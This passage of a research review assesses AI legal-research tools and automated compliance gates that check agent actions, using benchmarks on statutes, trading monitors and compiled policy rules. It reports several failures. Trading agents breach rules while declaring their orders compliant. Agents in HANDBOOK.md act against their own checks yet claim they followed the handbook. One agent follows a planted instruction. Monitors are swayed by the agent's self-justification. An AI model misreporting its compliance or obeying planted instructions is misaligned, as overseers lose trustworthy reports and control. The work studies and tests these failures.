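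According to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters* (2024), Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests, based on how customers use the tool, showed about 90% accuracy. Even that rate would leave about one answer in ten inaccurate. The 90% figure and the team's 42% could both be right, since they cover different questions and perhaps use different definitions of accuracy. The team notes in its published paper that only the vendors know what customers really ask, and that legal AI vendors report no benchmark results.

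The most serious objection to the study today is its age. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that it predates both Lexis Protégé, released in January 2025, and Westlaw's CoCounsel, which LLRX dates to August 2025. beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that the lawyer in *Farris* appears to have used CoCounsel after that release. However, a single case can't establish an error rate.

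### The Vals study of 2025

A later audit produced much better results. In July 2025 the evaluation company Vals AI put 200 questions from six US law firms to three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and to ChatGPT. Lawyers from another firm answered the same questions without generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded the answers to each question, without knowing who or what had written them. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) reports that the AI products were accurate on 78% to 81% of the questions they answered. All four beat the lawyers on accuracy, source quality and presentation. Their overall scores, which combine the three, were 74% to 78%, against 69% for the lawyers.

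An accuracy of 80% does not mean that 80% of the answers were right. Graders gave each answer up to three points:

| Points | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 3 | Correct, with at most minor omissions |
| 2 | Correct conclusion, with minor errors or omissions |
| 1 | Correct conclusion, with faults serious enough to make the answer unreliable |
| 0 | Wrong, or no answer |

Two tools can both score 80% but differ in how often they reach a wrong conclusion. One might earn full marks on 80% of questions and zero on the rest. The other might never reach a wrong conclusion but earn two of three points on 60% of questions and full marks on the rest (0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 67% = 80%). A gate that followed the tool's conclusion would be wrong in one case out of five with the first tool and never with the second.

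The number of zeros is therefore more useful to a gate's operator than the average. Vals AI gives no full breakdown but reports that the lawyers had fewer zeros than the AI products. The lawyers' answers were more often correct but too brief to earn full marks. Some of the AI products' zeros came from technical failures, which a gate could escalate. Even so, the lawyers' lower average does not show that they would make worse decisions about what to allow.

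AI tools can evidently find exceptions that people leave out, at least when a question invites a full explanation. Magesh and colleagues mostly did not measure this ability. The evidence comes from one question, whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofit organisations. It generally does not, but there are exceptions, such as associations that serve their members' financial interests. The AI products explained the exceptions and scored 80% to 100%, while the lawyers gave little beyond the statutory definition and scored 18%.

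By contrast, the lawyers outscored the AI products on a question about a California remedy for buyers when a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed "broker". The lawyers understood that the question concerned the sale of securities and scored 100%. The AI products misread it as a question about real estate, failed to find the right provisions, or both, and scored between 3% and 80%.

The study also made the search easier than it would be for many gates, which often have to determine for themselves which law applies. Each question came with an instruction such as "Search California primary law", because some products let users filter by jurisdiction. Vals AI acknowledges that this may not have fully tested the products' ability to find sources.

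Scores fell by an average of 14 points when a question involved more than one jurisdiction. Only 14 questions did, so the size of the drop is uncertain, and ChatGPT showed no drop. One of these questions asked how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application for financial assistance. The reference answer, dated March 2025, listed Colorado, Maryland and New York, and noted that Colorado's law would lapse on 1 July. None of the three legal products mentioned Colorado. ChatGPT answered in July, when the reference answer was going out of date, and found the two states whose laws were still in force. Vals AI expects tools designed for 50-state searches to do better, and Afane and colleagues tested tools of that kind.

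### Vendors that did not appear

Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication. Briefly's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*, a repost of a LawNext article, reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part in the benchmark, and that vLex agreed to but withdrew before the results came out. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) also reports that at least one major vendor did not want its results made public after taking part. In February 2025, Lexis+ AI had withdrawn from Vals AI's first report. Legal IT Insider's *Harvey and CoCounsel receive top scores* predicted that people would read that withdrawal as damning, "rightly or wrongly".

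Vendors have more reason to withdraw bad scores than good ones, so this rule probably makes the published scores look better than the market as a whole. If four products score 80% and a fifth scores 60%, withdrawing the fifth raises the published average from 76% to 80%. Nobody outside the study knows whether vLex scored low, and it may have withdrawn for other reasons. The 78% to 81% range is best read as a result for the four vendors willing to be included. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

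### Newer products, newer tests

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no independent, expert-graded audit of legal research by CoCounsel Legal, Lexis Protégé or Harvey, a widely used legal AI product. CoCounsel and Harvey were in Vals AI's first report, but according to Vals AI's *Industry Reports*, it covered seven tasks other than legal research, such as summarising documents and marking up contracts. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) includes Chinese legal products and deep-research tools, which search in many steps and write long reports, but it tests citations in Chinese legal reports and so provides little evidence about American products.

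Thomson Reuters has published its own evaluation of CoCounsel Legal, *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026). Experienced attorneys reviewed the tool's work on 50 tasks that would each take a lawyer about six hours, and they preferred its answer to the expert-written reference answer on nearly 40% of the tasks. That result is impressive, and it is also a reason not to treat reference answers as perfect. But the post gives no error rate, and Alexander works for the vendor. Like Magesh and colleagues, Alexander considers misgrounding potentially more dangerous than fabrication.

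Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) built eight RAG systems and compared them on European data protection law and Luxembourg's civil code in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* Between 8% and 48% of the answers contained at least one hallucinated claim. On data protection questions, GPT-5 hallucinated in 20% of its answers with a keyword search and in 36% with a search based on meaning. The definition of hallucination made a larger difference than the search method. The 36% includes claims that the evidence neither supported nor contradicted, and it falls to 5% if only contradicted claims are counted.

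*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the most demanding recent test, evaluated 13 models with access to web search and a database of court decisions, rather than commercial products. Practising attorneys wrote the 413 questions and listed everything a correct answer had to contain. An answer passed only if it met every requirement and its citations were valid. A language model graded the answers, so the test is not strictly an expert-graded audit. The grading model's pass-or-fail decisions matched the majority view of three attorneys on 86.7% of the answers checked, about as closely as the attorneys matched one another.

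The best model in the paper, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 42.9% of the questions. With partial credit it scored 85.4%, so the choice of scoring rule alone can halve a result. Searching clearly helped, because the same model passed only 8.7% of questions without tools. Newer models do better, with Gemini 4 Carbon now first on Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* leaderboard at 55.77%. That percentage equals 116 out of 208, the size of the benchmark's test set, so it is probably not strictly comparable with the 42.9%, which covers all 413 questions.

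A gate could still reach the right verdict from a failed answer. Averaged over the 13 models, about 27% of answers passed. In 29.5% of cases, the model missed at least one of the most important requirements, which always include the central legal conclusion. The other failures involved lesser requirements or bad citations. In 4.3% of cases, the answer met every requirement but had an invalid citation or one that did not lead to the claimed source, similar to a gate that reaches the right verdict but cites bad support for it.

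The models passed 20.4% of the questions that required them to reconcile several or conflicting authorities, compared with 29.9% of the others. Drozdov and colleagues found a gap in every model they tested. Montana's deduction rule, with its scattered exception, raises this kind of question.

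## What the tools leave out, measured against complete lists of statutes

A grader can notice that a tool missed Montana's exception only if they already know the exception exists. Measuring what share of such rules a tool misses requires a complete list of them.

Complete lists of legal rules are rare. *What Is the Law?* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) recounts that U.S. Justice Department lawyers began counting federal crimes in 1982 and after two years could offer only a rough guess of 3,000. Researchers therefore usually measure recall, the share of listed rules that a tool finds, against a list they believe is nearly complete. Measuring precision, the share of the rules a tool reports that really exist, doesn't require a list because a lawyer can look up each reported rule.

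Surani and colleagues tested their own system, the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA), this way. It found 99.8% of the 1,469 provisions on the fullest existing list of federal crimes, and another 514 that the list lacked. The method assumes that the tool and the list's compilers do not overlook the same rules, but the team concedes that they might, since both relied partly on keywords.

Suppose a code contains 900 rules in standard wording and 100 in unusual wording, and the list has 800 of the standard rules but only 10 of the unusual ones. A tool that finds 99% of the standard rules and 20% of the unusual ones would score 98% against the list, but its true recall would be 91%.

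### 1,647 questions about unemployment law

The U.S. Department of Labor publishes an unusually thorough comparison of the states' unemployment insurance laws. About half a dozen of its lawyers spend roughly six months compiling it, and the result is about 200 pages of tables. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (Hariri and Ho, 2025) turned the 2023 edition into a set of test questions called LaborBench. One table, for instance, lists the states that define "employer" differently from federal law. LaborBench includes a question about this for every state, and the reference answer is "yes" for states in the table and "no" for the rest. If the lawyers overlooked a state that belongs in the table, its reference answer is incorrectly "no".

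Afane and colleagues put 1,647 yes-or-no questions from LaborBench to STARA and to the 50-state survey tools in Westlaw and Lexis+ AI. Vals AI had expected more of such tools, but the two commercial ones did poorly:

| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Wrong "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RAG | 66% | 57% | 81% | not given |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% | 596 |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% | 97 |
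| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% | 181 |
| STARA, after corrections to the reference answers | 92% | 94% | 89% | 46 |

Afane and colleagues describe the RAG row as the best result from the earlier paper, but it matches the average that Hariri and Ho report across their RAG set-ups. Hariri and Ho's most accurate set-up reached 72%, so STARA leads the best standard RAG result by 11 points before any corrections. The RAG tests also used models from 2024, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and current models would probably do better.

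On average, for every 100 questions whose reference answer was "yes", the models without retrieval missed about 49 and the models with retrieval missed about 19. But for every 100 such questions, both groups also gave about 62 wrong "yes" answers to other questions. The comparison is rough because the two averages cover slightly different sets of models. Still, it suggests that retrieval helped the models find existing rules but did little to stop them from reporting nonexistent ones.

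For a gate, the next thing to know is how often each tool says "yes" when the right answer is "no". That depends on how many questions have the answer "no", and Afane and colleagues give figures that don't fit together. They compare the tools with a baseline that always answers "yes". If p is the share of questions whose answer is "yes", this baseline has an accuracy of p and an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of

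F1 = 2p / (1 + p).

Their table gives the baseline an accuracy of 50% and an F1 of 67%, which means half the answers are "yes". Their text gives an F1 of 73%, which would require about 57% to be "yes". The error counts and rates for the three tools point to a share of 40% to 45%, and the averages from Hariri and Ho imply about 42%.

The lower range seems most likely, since two papers' results support it. In that range, Westlaw's tool wrongly answered "yes" to about 60% to 66% of the questions whose reference answer was "no", STARA to 18% to 20%, and Lexis+ AI to 10% or 11%. If half the reference answers are "yes", the rates rise to 72%, 22% and 12%. Westlaw's rate could be even higher, because its query length limit excluded some complex questions from the test.

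The uncertainty also affects one of the paper's headline comparisons. Afane and colleagues report that both commercial tools had a lower F1 than the baseline. If 42% of the correct answers were "yes", the baseline's F1 would be only 59%, below Westlaw's 64%. But Westlaw's tool would still be no more accurate than a program that always answered "no", since both would be right 58% of the time.

### When a missed rule blocks and when it allows

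One LaborBench question is about the food-stamp deduction, which a statute authorises in Alabama but not in Alaska. STARA answered correctly for both states. Westlaw's tool answered "yes" for both, and Lexis+ AI left both off its list.

A compliance check that relied on Lexis+ AI would block a lawful deduction in Alabama, while one that relied on Westlaw's tool would allow an unlawful deduction in Alaska.

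The directions reverse when the rule protects the claimant, as with Montana's exception. Suppose an agent proposes to recover an overpayment of unemployment benefits in California. The claimant owes nothing if there was no fraud, she was not at fault, and recovery would be "against equity and good conscience". The Department of Labor's table listed only a waiver for financial hardship, so a gate that relied on it could allow a recovery that the statute forbids.

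In Utah, if the department's own mistake caused an overpayment, the department cannot recover its attorney fees, but the claimant still has to repay the money. A gate that treated this provision as a full waiver would block a lawful recovery.

| What the gate looks for | It misses a rule that exists | It reports a rule that doesn't exist |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that authorises the action | False block (Alabama's deduction) | False permission (Alaska's deduction) |
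| A rule that forbids the action | False permission (California's waiver) | False block (Utah's supposed waiver) |

The 596 wrong "yes" answers cannot all be counted as false permissions, because LaborBench mixes questions about authorisations and waivers with purely descriptive ones, such as how a state calculates weekly benefits. Afane and colleagues do not break down the error counts by type of rule.

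The food-stamp deduction needs one search for the authorising statute and another for exceptions. A tool that seldom answers "yes", such as Lexis+ AI, would prevent most false permissions in the first search because it would rarely invent a statute, but it would cause them in the second because it could easily miss an exception. If its recall of 29% also held for exceptions, a gate would overlook about seven in ten of them.

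### High recall from a tool that nearly always says yes

Westlaw's tool had the highest recall of the three, at 91%, but recall doesn't count wrong additions, so a tool that always answered "yes" would score 100%. Some states let employers make voluntary extra contributions to the unemployment fund to get a lower tax rate, and the Department of Labor listed 28 such states. STARA and Westlaw's tool had the same recall on this test because each found 24 of them, but STARA wrongly added one state and Westlaw's tool wrongly added 16.

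Some of these 16 errors were blatant. For Tennessee, Westlaw's tool gave a 120-day deadline for the payments and described them as non-refundable. The section it cited exists but contains neither provision. For Virginia, it stated that the statutes did not mention a deadline but still answered "yes", based on "general practice". A gate that queried this tool for authority to make such a payment would have received a confident answer, often with a real citation, whether or not the authority existed.

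The results were similar for the food-stamp question. Westlaw's tool named 21 states that the Department of Labor had not listed, and only one was correct. The tool repeatedly mistook other powers, such as deducting child support or recovering overpaid unemployment benefits, for the one in question.

Westlaw's tool was at a disadvantage because it limited questions to 300 characters, while Lexis+ AI allowed 5,000. In one published example, the team's shortened prompt changed the question. The other tools had to determine whether a state's law deals specifically with alcohol and drugs, while Westlaw's had to determine whether employers other than the last one count when a worker is disqualified for gross misconduct. Some of its errors may therefore come from the prompts, although a short prompt is unlikely to explain an invented deadline.

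Lexis+ AI sometimes changed its answers depending on how many states it covered at once. Afane and colleagues asked it 24 questions twice, once in a survey of all states and once for three states at a time. It changed 12 of its answers, and its accuracy was 66% in the full survey and 83% in the narrower mode. The narrower mode is closer to how a gate would use the tool, since a gate usually needs the law of one state. The sample is small, but the results suggest that a 50-state score may understate how well the same tool can check a single action.

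### How STARA searches, and what its filter can lose

Standard RAG retrieves a few passages that resemble the question. The set-ups that Hariri and Ho tested retrieved the five closest passages and gave the model the full sections containing them. In a hand-checked sample of 30 answers, the right section was among those retrieved 93% of the time, but the model cited it only 73% of the time. When it did, its answer was correct only 79% of the time. So most of the errors in this small sample came after retrieval.

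STARA works through a code more systematically. It first splits the code into its smallest numbered units and records each unit's place in the hierarchy of titles, chapters and sections. It then combines or divides the units to make passages of about 1,000 words. Surani and colleagues found that passages under 100 words often lacked context and that models struggled with those over 2,000.

Next, STARA adds the context a reader would need to understand each passage, including the headings above it, definitions from elsewhere in the code, text from cross-references, the opening words of any list it belongs to, and later clauses that modify it. For example, one federal provision mentions only cost savings from transfers to "the Corporation". A general-purpose RAG system returned that text with the passages around it. STARA added the definition of "the Corporation", which is a federal development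 finance body, and the list's opening words, which show that the item is part of a plan the President must send to Congress.

Finally, a language model turns the user's question into detailed criteria and applies them to one passage at a time, so a relevant passage can't be pushed out of the top five results by one that merely looks more similar to the question. This design suits rules like Montana's, where the requirement to deduct and its exception are in different places, but LaborBench does not test whether STARA would apply that exception to a particular claimant.

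Reading every passage takes a lot of computing time, so STARA normally applies a keyword filter first. For LaborBench, a passage had to contain a general term such as "unemployment" or "benefit", and also a term related to one of the five questions in the batch. Passages that failed either test never reached the model, so STARA could miss a rule that used unexpected wording.

Afane and colleagues believe this happened. They count 69 rules that STARA missed, 24 of them on just two questions. One asked whether claimants may look only for part-time work, and the other whether a state covers more nonprofit organisations than federal law requires. States word their nonprofit rules in many ways. A user can switch the filter off and have the model read everything, though this costs more.

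STARA also missed rules on part-time work in Utah, Oregon and Nevada because those states put them in regulations or policy documents, and STARA had searched only statutes. RegLab's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the statutes of all 50 states and the federal regulations among the codes the system supports, but not state regulations.

STARA would also be too slow to run before each payment. Even with the filter, it took about 20 minutes to answer five questions for one state. It would be more practical for an operator to run the search in advance, store the rules it finds, and repeat it whenever the law changes.

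### Errors in the reference answers

Many of STARA's apparent mistakes turned out to be correct when the team checked them. The first signs came from a question about which states have programmes that let unemployed people keep their benefits while starting a business. The Department of Labor listed ten states. STARA found nine of them and five more, and the statutes supported all five.

The team then checked all 181 of STARA's "yes" answers that had been scored as wrong. In 135 of them, the state did have the provision and the department's lawyers had omitted it. Michigan had nine such omissions in 31 questions. The largest group concerned waivers of overpayments, as in the California example, where an omission could lead a gate to approve collecting money that a claimant does not owe.

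These corrections raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92% and its precision from 76% to 94%. Its remaining 46 wrong "yes" answers are roughly 5% to 7% of the questions whose corrected answer is "no", depending on which of the proportions above is right.

The gaps made at least 135 of the 1,647 reference answers wrong, so a perfect tool would have scored at most about 92% on the original version, while a tool that copied the department's tables, omissions included, would have scored 100%.

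The corrected 92% is not directly comparable with the commercial tools' scores because the team did not recheck those tools' answers in full. It did so for only three questions, where 5 of the 47 "yes" answers from Westlaw's tool that had seemed wrong proved correct, as did 3 of Lexis+ AI's 8 and 7 of STARA's 9. Westlaw's tool answered "yes" so often that it was probably also right about many of the 135 provisions. But even if it had answered "yes" to all of them, 461 of its 596 errors would remain. The corrections could lower Lexis+ AI's score, since each of the 135 provisions it failed to report would count as a new omission.

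STARA's corrected score may be too high. The team did not systematically recheck cases where STARA and the department both found nothing, so rules that both missed still count as correct "no" answers. Some of the corrections also involved judgment. Minnesota, one of the five added states, has a programme that the team considered equivalent to the others, and California and Washington have statutes but no active programme. The people making these decisions were not fully independent, since some had helped to develop STARA.

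Many of the 44 remaining reasoning errors came from old law. Michigan's code still contains a benefit formula that applies only to claims from before October 2000, and STARA reported it as one of the state's methods. Afane and colleagues attribute this partly to the question, which did not say whether expired rules count. That may be fair for a survey of statutes, but a compliance gate that applies an expired rule makes an error.

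### Omitted exceptions in the work of legal agents

LaborBench's questions are about whether a rule exists. In *LexAgentHallu* (September 2026), Zhou, Zheng and colleagues tested the next step, in which AI agents look up the law and apply it to a set of facts. Their benchmark has 3,414 questions and cases from Chinese law. They ran 18 combinations of models and agent software on it, most with tools for finding statutes, fetching the exact text of an article and checking whether it fits the facts.

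The benchmark tracks 19 kinds of legal error, and two of them are especially relevant to a gate. One is omitting an exception, a defence or a limiting condition that decides the case. The other is misstating the elements of a rule, the conditions that must all hold for it to apply. An agent might leave one out or add one that is not in the law. For example, it might claim that a company is bound by an unauthorised salesperson's contract only if someone was at fault, when the law instead requires that the customer acted in good faith and had reason to trust the salesperson.

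For each question, a language model used a verified answer to draft a checklist of possible errors, which legal experts then revised. Another model searched the agent's whole record of work, including its reasoning and tool use, for these errors. Even the best combination, Gemini 3.1 Pro with a common agent design called ReAct, made at least one error of law or procedure in 89% of its runs. Among runs that answered an objective question correctly, an average of 68% still contained a legal error.

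These numbers are not everyday error rates, because Zhou and colleagues kept a closed question only if six other models had failed it on all four attempts each. The grading is also very sensitive to small mistakes by the judging model, which agreed with human experts on 86.9% of decisions. If that model had an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each item on a checklist, a flawless answer with 15 items would have a 54% chance of at least one false flag. A steadier measure is the share of applicable kinds of legal error that appeared in a run, which averaged between 26% and 36% across the 18 combinations.

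The headline figures combine omitted exceptions with other kinds of legal error, so they give no rate for omissions alone. The grading rule also excludes many omissions, because the judging model was told to count a missing exception only if it decided the case, the agent ignored it completely, and the final answer was wrong as a result. Under that rule, an omitted exception cannot contribute to the 68%, which covers only correct answers.

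## Controlled tests of checks that apply written rules to agent actions

Most of the evidence so far comes from tools that answer questions about the law. Three studies from 2026 come closer to testing a compliance gate: they test whether a check can tell a permitted action from a forbidden one. In all three, the researchers supplied the rules, so the results show how well models and code apply a rule they already have, not how well they find it.

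Agents often break rules they have just read. In *ReguSim*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had language models trade in a simulated stock market, where a program rejected any order that broke the rules. One setting imitates China's mainland exchanges, with a 10% limit on daily price moves and a ban on reselling shares on the day of purchase. A trader running on DeepSeek V4 Pro noted that the price had risen 15.4%, "far exceeding the 10% daily band", then tried to sell 900 shares at that price and declared the order compliant. Even newer models told to stay within the rules broke a market rule in 7% to 14% of orders, though avoiding some of these breaches may have required purchase records that were missing from the prompt.

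In an earlier run, removing the rules from V4 Pro's prompt raised its share of rule-breaking orders from 10.0% to 21.7%.

An operator can't rely on the agent's tools or its reports to reveal a breach. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) points out that in common test environments, a booking tool carries out any well-formed request without returning an error, even if the policy forbids it. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), which tests whether agents follow long handbooks, found that agents often ran a required check and then acted against its result. Nearly every failed run ended with the agent confidently stating that it had followed the handbook.

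### Models as monitors of trading orders

Luo and colleagues also tested models as separate checks, which they call monitors. They took 256 orders from V4 Pro's trading sessions. The engine had accepted half of them and rejected the other half, with 32 rejections for each of four reasons. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash then judged whether each order should go through, under four conditions:

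| Condition | What the monitor received |
|---|---|
| C1 | The rules, exact figures for the market and the trader's account, and the order |
| C2 | The same, plus the trader's reasoning and its statement about compliance |
| C3 | The same as C2, plus an instruction to check the order against cash, holdings, same-day purchases, the price limit and other constraints |
| C4 | The same as C2, plus the engine's decision and its reasons |

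C4 gives away the answer, so it tests only whether a monitor makes use of a decision that someone else has already made.

Two of the four reasons for rejection, the price limit and the resale ban, are market regulations. No monitor accepted an order that broke either of them in any condition, across 1,010 valid judgments, although these cover only 64 different orders from one trading model. A third reason was a cap on positions relative to the account's value, and monitors wrongly accepted orders that exceeded it in 12 of 494 judgments.

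Nearly all the false permissions came from the fourth type, which the team labels "insufficient". The table gives the number of these orders that each monitor accepted, leaving out invalid replies:

| Monitor | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 of 31 (48%) | 19 of 32 (59%) | 13 of 31 (42%) | 1 of 32 (3%) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22 of 31 (71%) | 23 of 32 (72%) | 20 of 32 (63%) | 17 of 31 (55%) |
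| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6 of 32 (19%) | 18 of 32 (56%) | 1 of 32 (3%) | 0 of 32 (0%) |
| Kimi K3 | 23 of 29 (79%) | 20 of 26 (77%) | 17 of 23 (74%) | 1 of 26 (4%) |

"Insufficient" means that the trader did not have enough cash to buy the shares or enough shares to sell. The team classes this as an operational failure, not a regulatory breach. These orders account for 216 of the 228 false permissions in the whole test. The overall rates, which run from 6% to 20% in C1, therefore depend heavily on the share of rejected orders that are of this type, which the team set at a quarter. If the test had used only the two regulatory types, these rates would all have been zero.

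The paper does not explain why these orders were so hard to judge. Perhaps a monitor looking for breaches of market rules assumes that the trader can pay. Claude Fable's results fit this explanation, since an explicit instruction to check cash and holdings cut its false permissions from 18 to 1. But the same instruction barely helped the other three.

The shortfalls may also have been tiny. The traders saw prices rounded to the cent and cash rounded to the dollar, while the engine used exact figures. Suppose a trader sees a price of $102.30 and cash of $10,230, and orders 100 shares. If the exact price is $102.304 and the exact cash is $10,230.10, the order costs 30 cents more than the trader has. A monitor has to multiply precisely to detect this, and even then might not treat 30 cents as a reason to reject the order. That could be why DeepSeek V4.1 Flash accepted 17 of these orders after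 being shown that the engine had rejected them. If so, the monitors might do much better on large shortfalls.

Small amounts can still matter legally. In the unemployment example, a $60 deduction would be unlawful if only $59.70 of the payment remained after child support.

The trader's reasoning misled one monitor, Claude Fable, which accepted 8 of the 128 rejected orders in C1 and 19 in C2, even though every prompt included an instruction not to treat that reasoning as authoritative. The instruction to check each figure reduced the number accepted to 2. The other monitors showed no clear change. It is safer to withhold the agent's justification from a gate, or at least to require the gate to check each claim in it.

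The monitors did not achieve their results by rejecting everything. Across all four conditions, they wrongly blocked only three acceptable orders.

### Turning a clause into code

*NOMOS* uses a model only to compile the written policy, and code then decides whether each tool call may run. The researchers give the compiler the whole policy, so it has nothing to retrieve.

To compile the airline clause "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", a program first separates it from the rest of the policy. A model then matches it to a condition from a fixed list (the booking is in basic economy) and to the tool it governs (the one that changes a booking's flights). The model does this five times, and the compiler keeps the results that appear in most of the runs. Next, a program checks whether the rule can work, for example whether the tool exists and takes the booking number needed to look up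 the cabin. The finished rule blocks any call to that tool when the airline's records show a basic economy booking.

The tests before release are essential. A retail clause required agents to authenticate the customer at the start of a conversation. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform authentication, so the agent could never have authenticated anyone. When the team switched off all these tests in an experiment, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function.

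A rule can also run without errors and still have the wrong meaning. A telecoms policy told agents to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment. The compiled rule instead banned payment requests while a bill was overdue. The team caught this by replaying old conversations, in which the rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests made in successful runs.

The main test used simulated airline and retail customers from a public benchmark, τ²-bench. To avoid grading the gate by its own rules, the team wrote separate reference rules by hand and applied them to every change the agent made:

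| | Forbidden changes without the gate | Forbidden changes with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 234 of 353 (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) |
| Retail | 188 of 611 (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) |

The starting rates are high partly because the agent ran on a small model, Gemma 4 26B, and partly because the reference rules require a new "yes" from the customer for every change. If one "yes" can cover several changes announced together, the airline rate falls from 36.8% to 2.6% and the retail rate from 13.6% to 5.3%. With the gate, the agent completed 47.6% of airline tasks, up from 39.2%, and 50.2% of retail tasks, down slightly from 52.4%.

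The percentages in the table are shares of the changes that went through, whereas a false permission rate is the share of forbidden calls that a check allows. The paper's replay of the ungated agent's calls provides the numbers needed to calculate that rate. In that replay, the compiled rules refused 228 of the 234 airline calls that the reference rules forbid, and 153 of 190 in retail. The false permission rates are therefore 2.6% for airline and 19.5% for retail.

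Recorded calls are a fair test of a check like this because fixed code always gives the same answer for the same input. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) confirmed this for its own coded check, which made the same decisions on 2,975 calls whether it ran afterwards or in a simulation of live use.

### What the compiled gate refused

To estimate the cost in false blocks, the *NOMOS* team collected the calls that the gate would have refused in runs where the ungated agent completed its task. There were 43 for the airline and 66 for retail. A model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the full policy and the conversation, and considered 21 of the airline calls and 36 of the retail calls to be permitted. That is just over half of all the refusals, but most of the 57 disputed calls are not clear mistakes:

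| Disputed refusals | What they turned on |
|---|---|
| 48 | Whether one "yes" from the customer covers several changes |
| 6 | Whether the agent had authenticated the customer. The transcripts show that the gate was right |
| 3 | A cabin upgrade on a basic economy booking. The gate was wrong |

The 48 refusals come from an ambiguity in the policy, which requires "explicit user confirmation (yes)" before an action. The compiled gate applies the strict reading every time. In live use the agent can ask the customer again, so a refusal usually leads to one extra question.

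The three clear errors came from the basic economy clause described above. Another clause lets customers change cabin if they keep the same flights, but the compiled rule blocks every call to the tool that changes flights or cabins. In effect, the compiler left out an exception stated elsewhere in the document, as a search might miss Montana's exception. Because the airline's exception allows an action, omitting it causes false blocks.

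In the sample, the gate refused 15 calls under this rule, all of them attempts to change only the cabin. Four of the refusals were wrong, including one that the judge had agreed with after misreading the same clause. The judge classified the other 11 calls as forbidden, but for reasons that the gate does not encode, such as how the agent had presented the price difference. If the judge was right about those 11, the gate was correct to refuse most of the calls, but for the wrong reason.

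The hand-written reference rules contain the same mistake about cabin changes. All these refusals therefore counted as correct when the two sets of rules were compared, and only the model judge revealed the error.

The judge was unreliable too. In a separate audit of 160 calls, it disagreed with the reference rules on 77, and the transcripts showed that it had the facts wrong in 30 of those. For example, it treated bookings made 23 hours earlier as too old for a 24-hour cancellation rule. Only three of the disagreements were clear misses by the reference rules, and nearly all the rest were about how to interpret the policy. The figures of 21 out of 43 and 36 out of 66 are therefore best treated as counts of cases to investigate, not as false block rates.

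False blocks were much more common in a test based on Slack, the workplace messaging service. To protect the agent from instructions that attackers plant in messages, the compiled rules let it contact only people and open only links that the user had named. Successful attacks fell from 70.5% to zero, but completion of ordinary tasks also fell, from 90.5% to 14.3%. Ordinary Slack tasks include summarising an article that a colleague posted, which requires the agent to open a link the user hasn't named.

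### Clauses that never became code

The compiled gate allows every call that no rule blocks. If the compiler misses a clause, the gate allows calls that break only that clause, and nothing at run time indicates that a rule is missing. This is the error of taking "no prohibition found" to mean "permitted", but here the search for prohibitions happens when someone compiles the policy.

In *NOMOS*, 21 of the 40 forbidden retail changes that got past the gate broke two clauses that the compiler did not encode. One limits where a refund can go, and the other forbids exchanging an item for the same item. Most of the others got through because the compiler had not attached the confirmation rule to the tool that changes a customer's address. The compiler proposed rules from only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy.

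The original reference rules used to measure violations also did not properly cover the two missing clauses. The team added them only after the model judge's audit. The measured rate of forbidden retail changes under the gate then rose from 3.3% to 6.9%, although the gate had not changed. There may be further violations of clauses that appear in neither set of rules.

Compilation can also weaken a clause. One travel policy allowed new calendar events only if the user had requested their title and participants. The compiled rule checked only whether the user had asked for some change. In one test, the user asked the agent to send an email, which satisfied the rule. The agent then followed a planted instruction to add a hotel booking to the calendar.

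An operator could reduce these false permissions by blocking or escalating any consequential call that no rule covers. The operator would then need a rule for every kind of permitted change, and any rule the compiler missed would lead to false blocks instead.

### Correct results reached the wrong way

A check that looks only at the result can also miss violations. *CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who phones her bank to dispute a transaction. If the bank requires written confirmation, US rules oblige it to tell her so during the call and give her the address to send it to. An agent that skips this step files the same dispute as one that follows it, so the bank's records look identical.

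The researchers ran seven models on 120 simulated customer service tasks. One check compared the final records with what the customer wanted. A second check examined the conversation and tool calls, using coded rules for things like the order of steps and a model to judge meaning. The researchers derived the rules from published regulations and company procedures and supplied the relevant ones for each task. The second check ran after the conversation ended, so it could not block actions as the agent took them.

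Of the 840 runs, 582 reached the right outcome, but 466 of those, or 80%, broke at least one procedural requirement. The team calls these runs false passes. The gap was widest in banking:

| Field | Right outcome | Right outcome and right procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 94.3% | 5.7% |
| Government benefits | 84.3% | 4.3% |
| Insurance | 80.7% | 17.9% |
| Utilities | 75.7% | 26.4% |
| Telecommunications | 67.1% | 26.4% |
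| Healthcare | 13.6% | 2.1% |

Not all of these failures would be illegal, because a single minor fault was enough to fail a run and some requirements came from company procedure. In 47 of the false passes, for example, an insurance agent had not read the policy summary before checking whether the person reporting a claim was authorized to do so. Software engineers, not lawyers, reviewed how the team had turned regulations into rules. The agents also ran on models older than GPT-6 Astra, which the team used only as an alternative judge. Still, these points can't easily explain such a large gap. An expert who reviewed 120 of the runs while the team was refining the judge agreed with 83 of its 87 failing verdicts.

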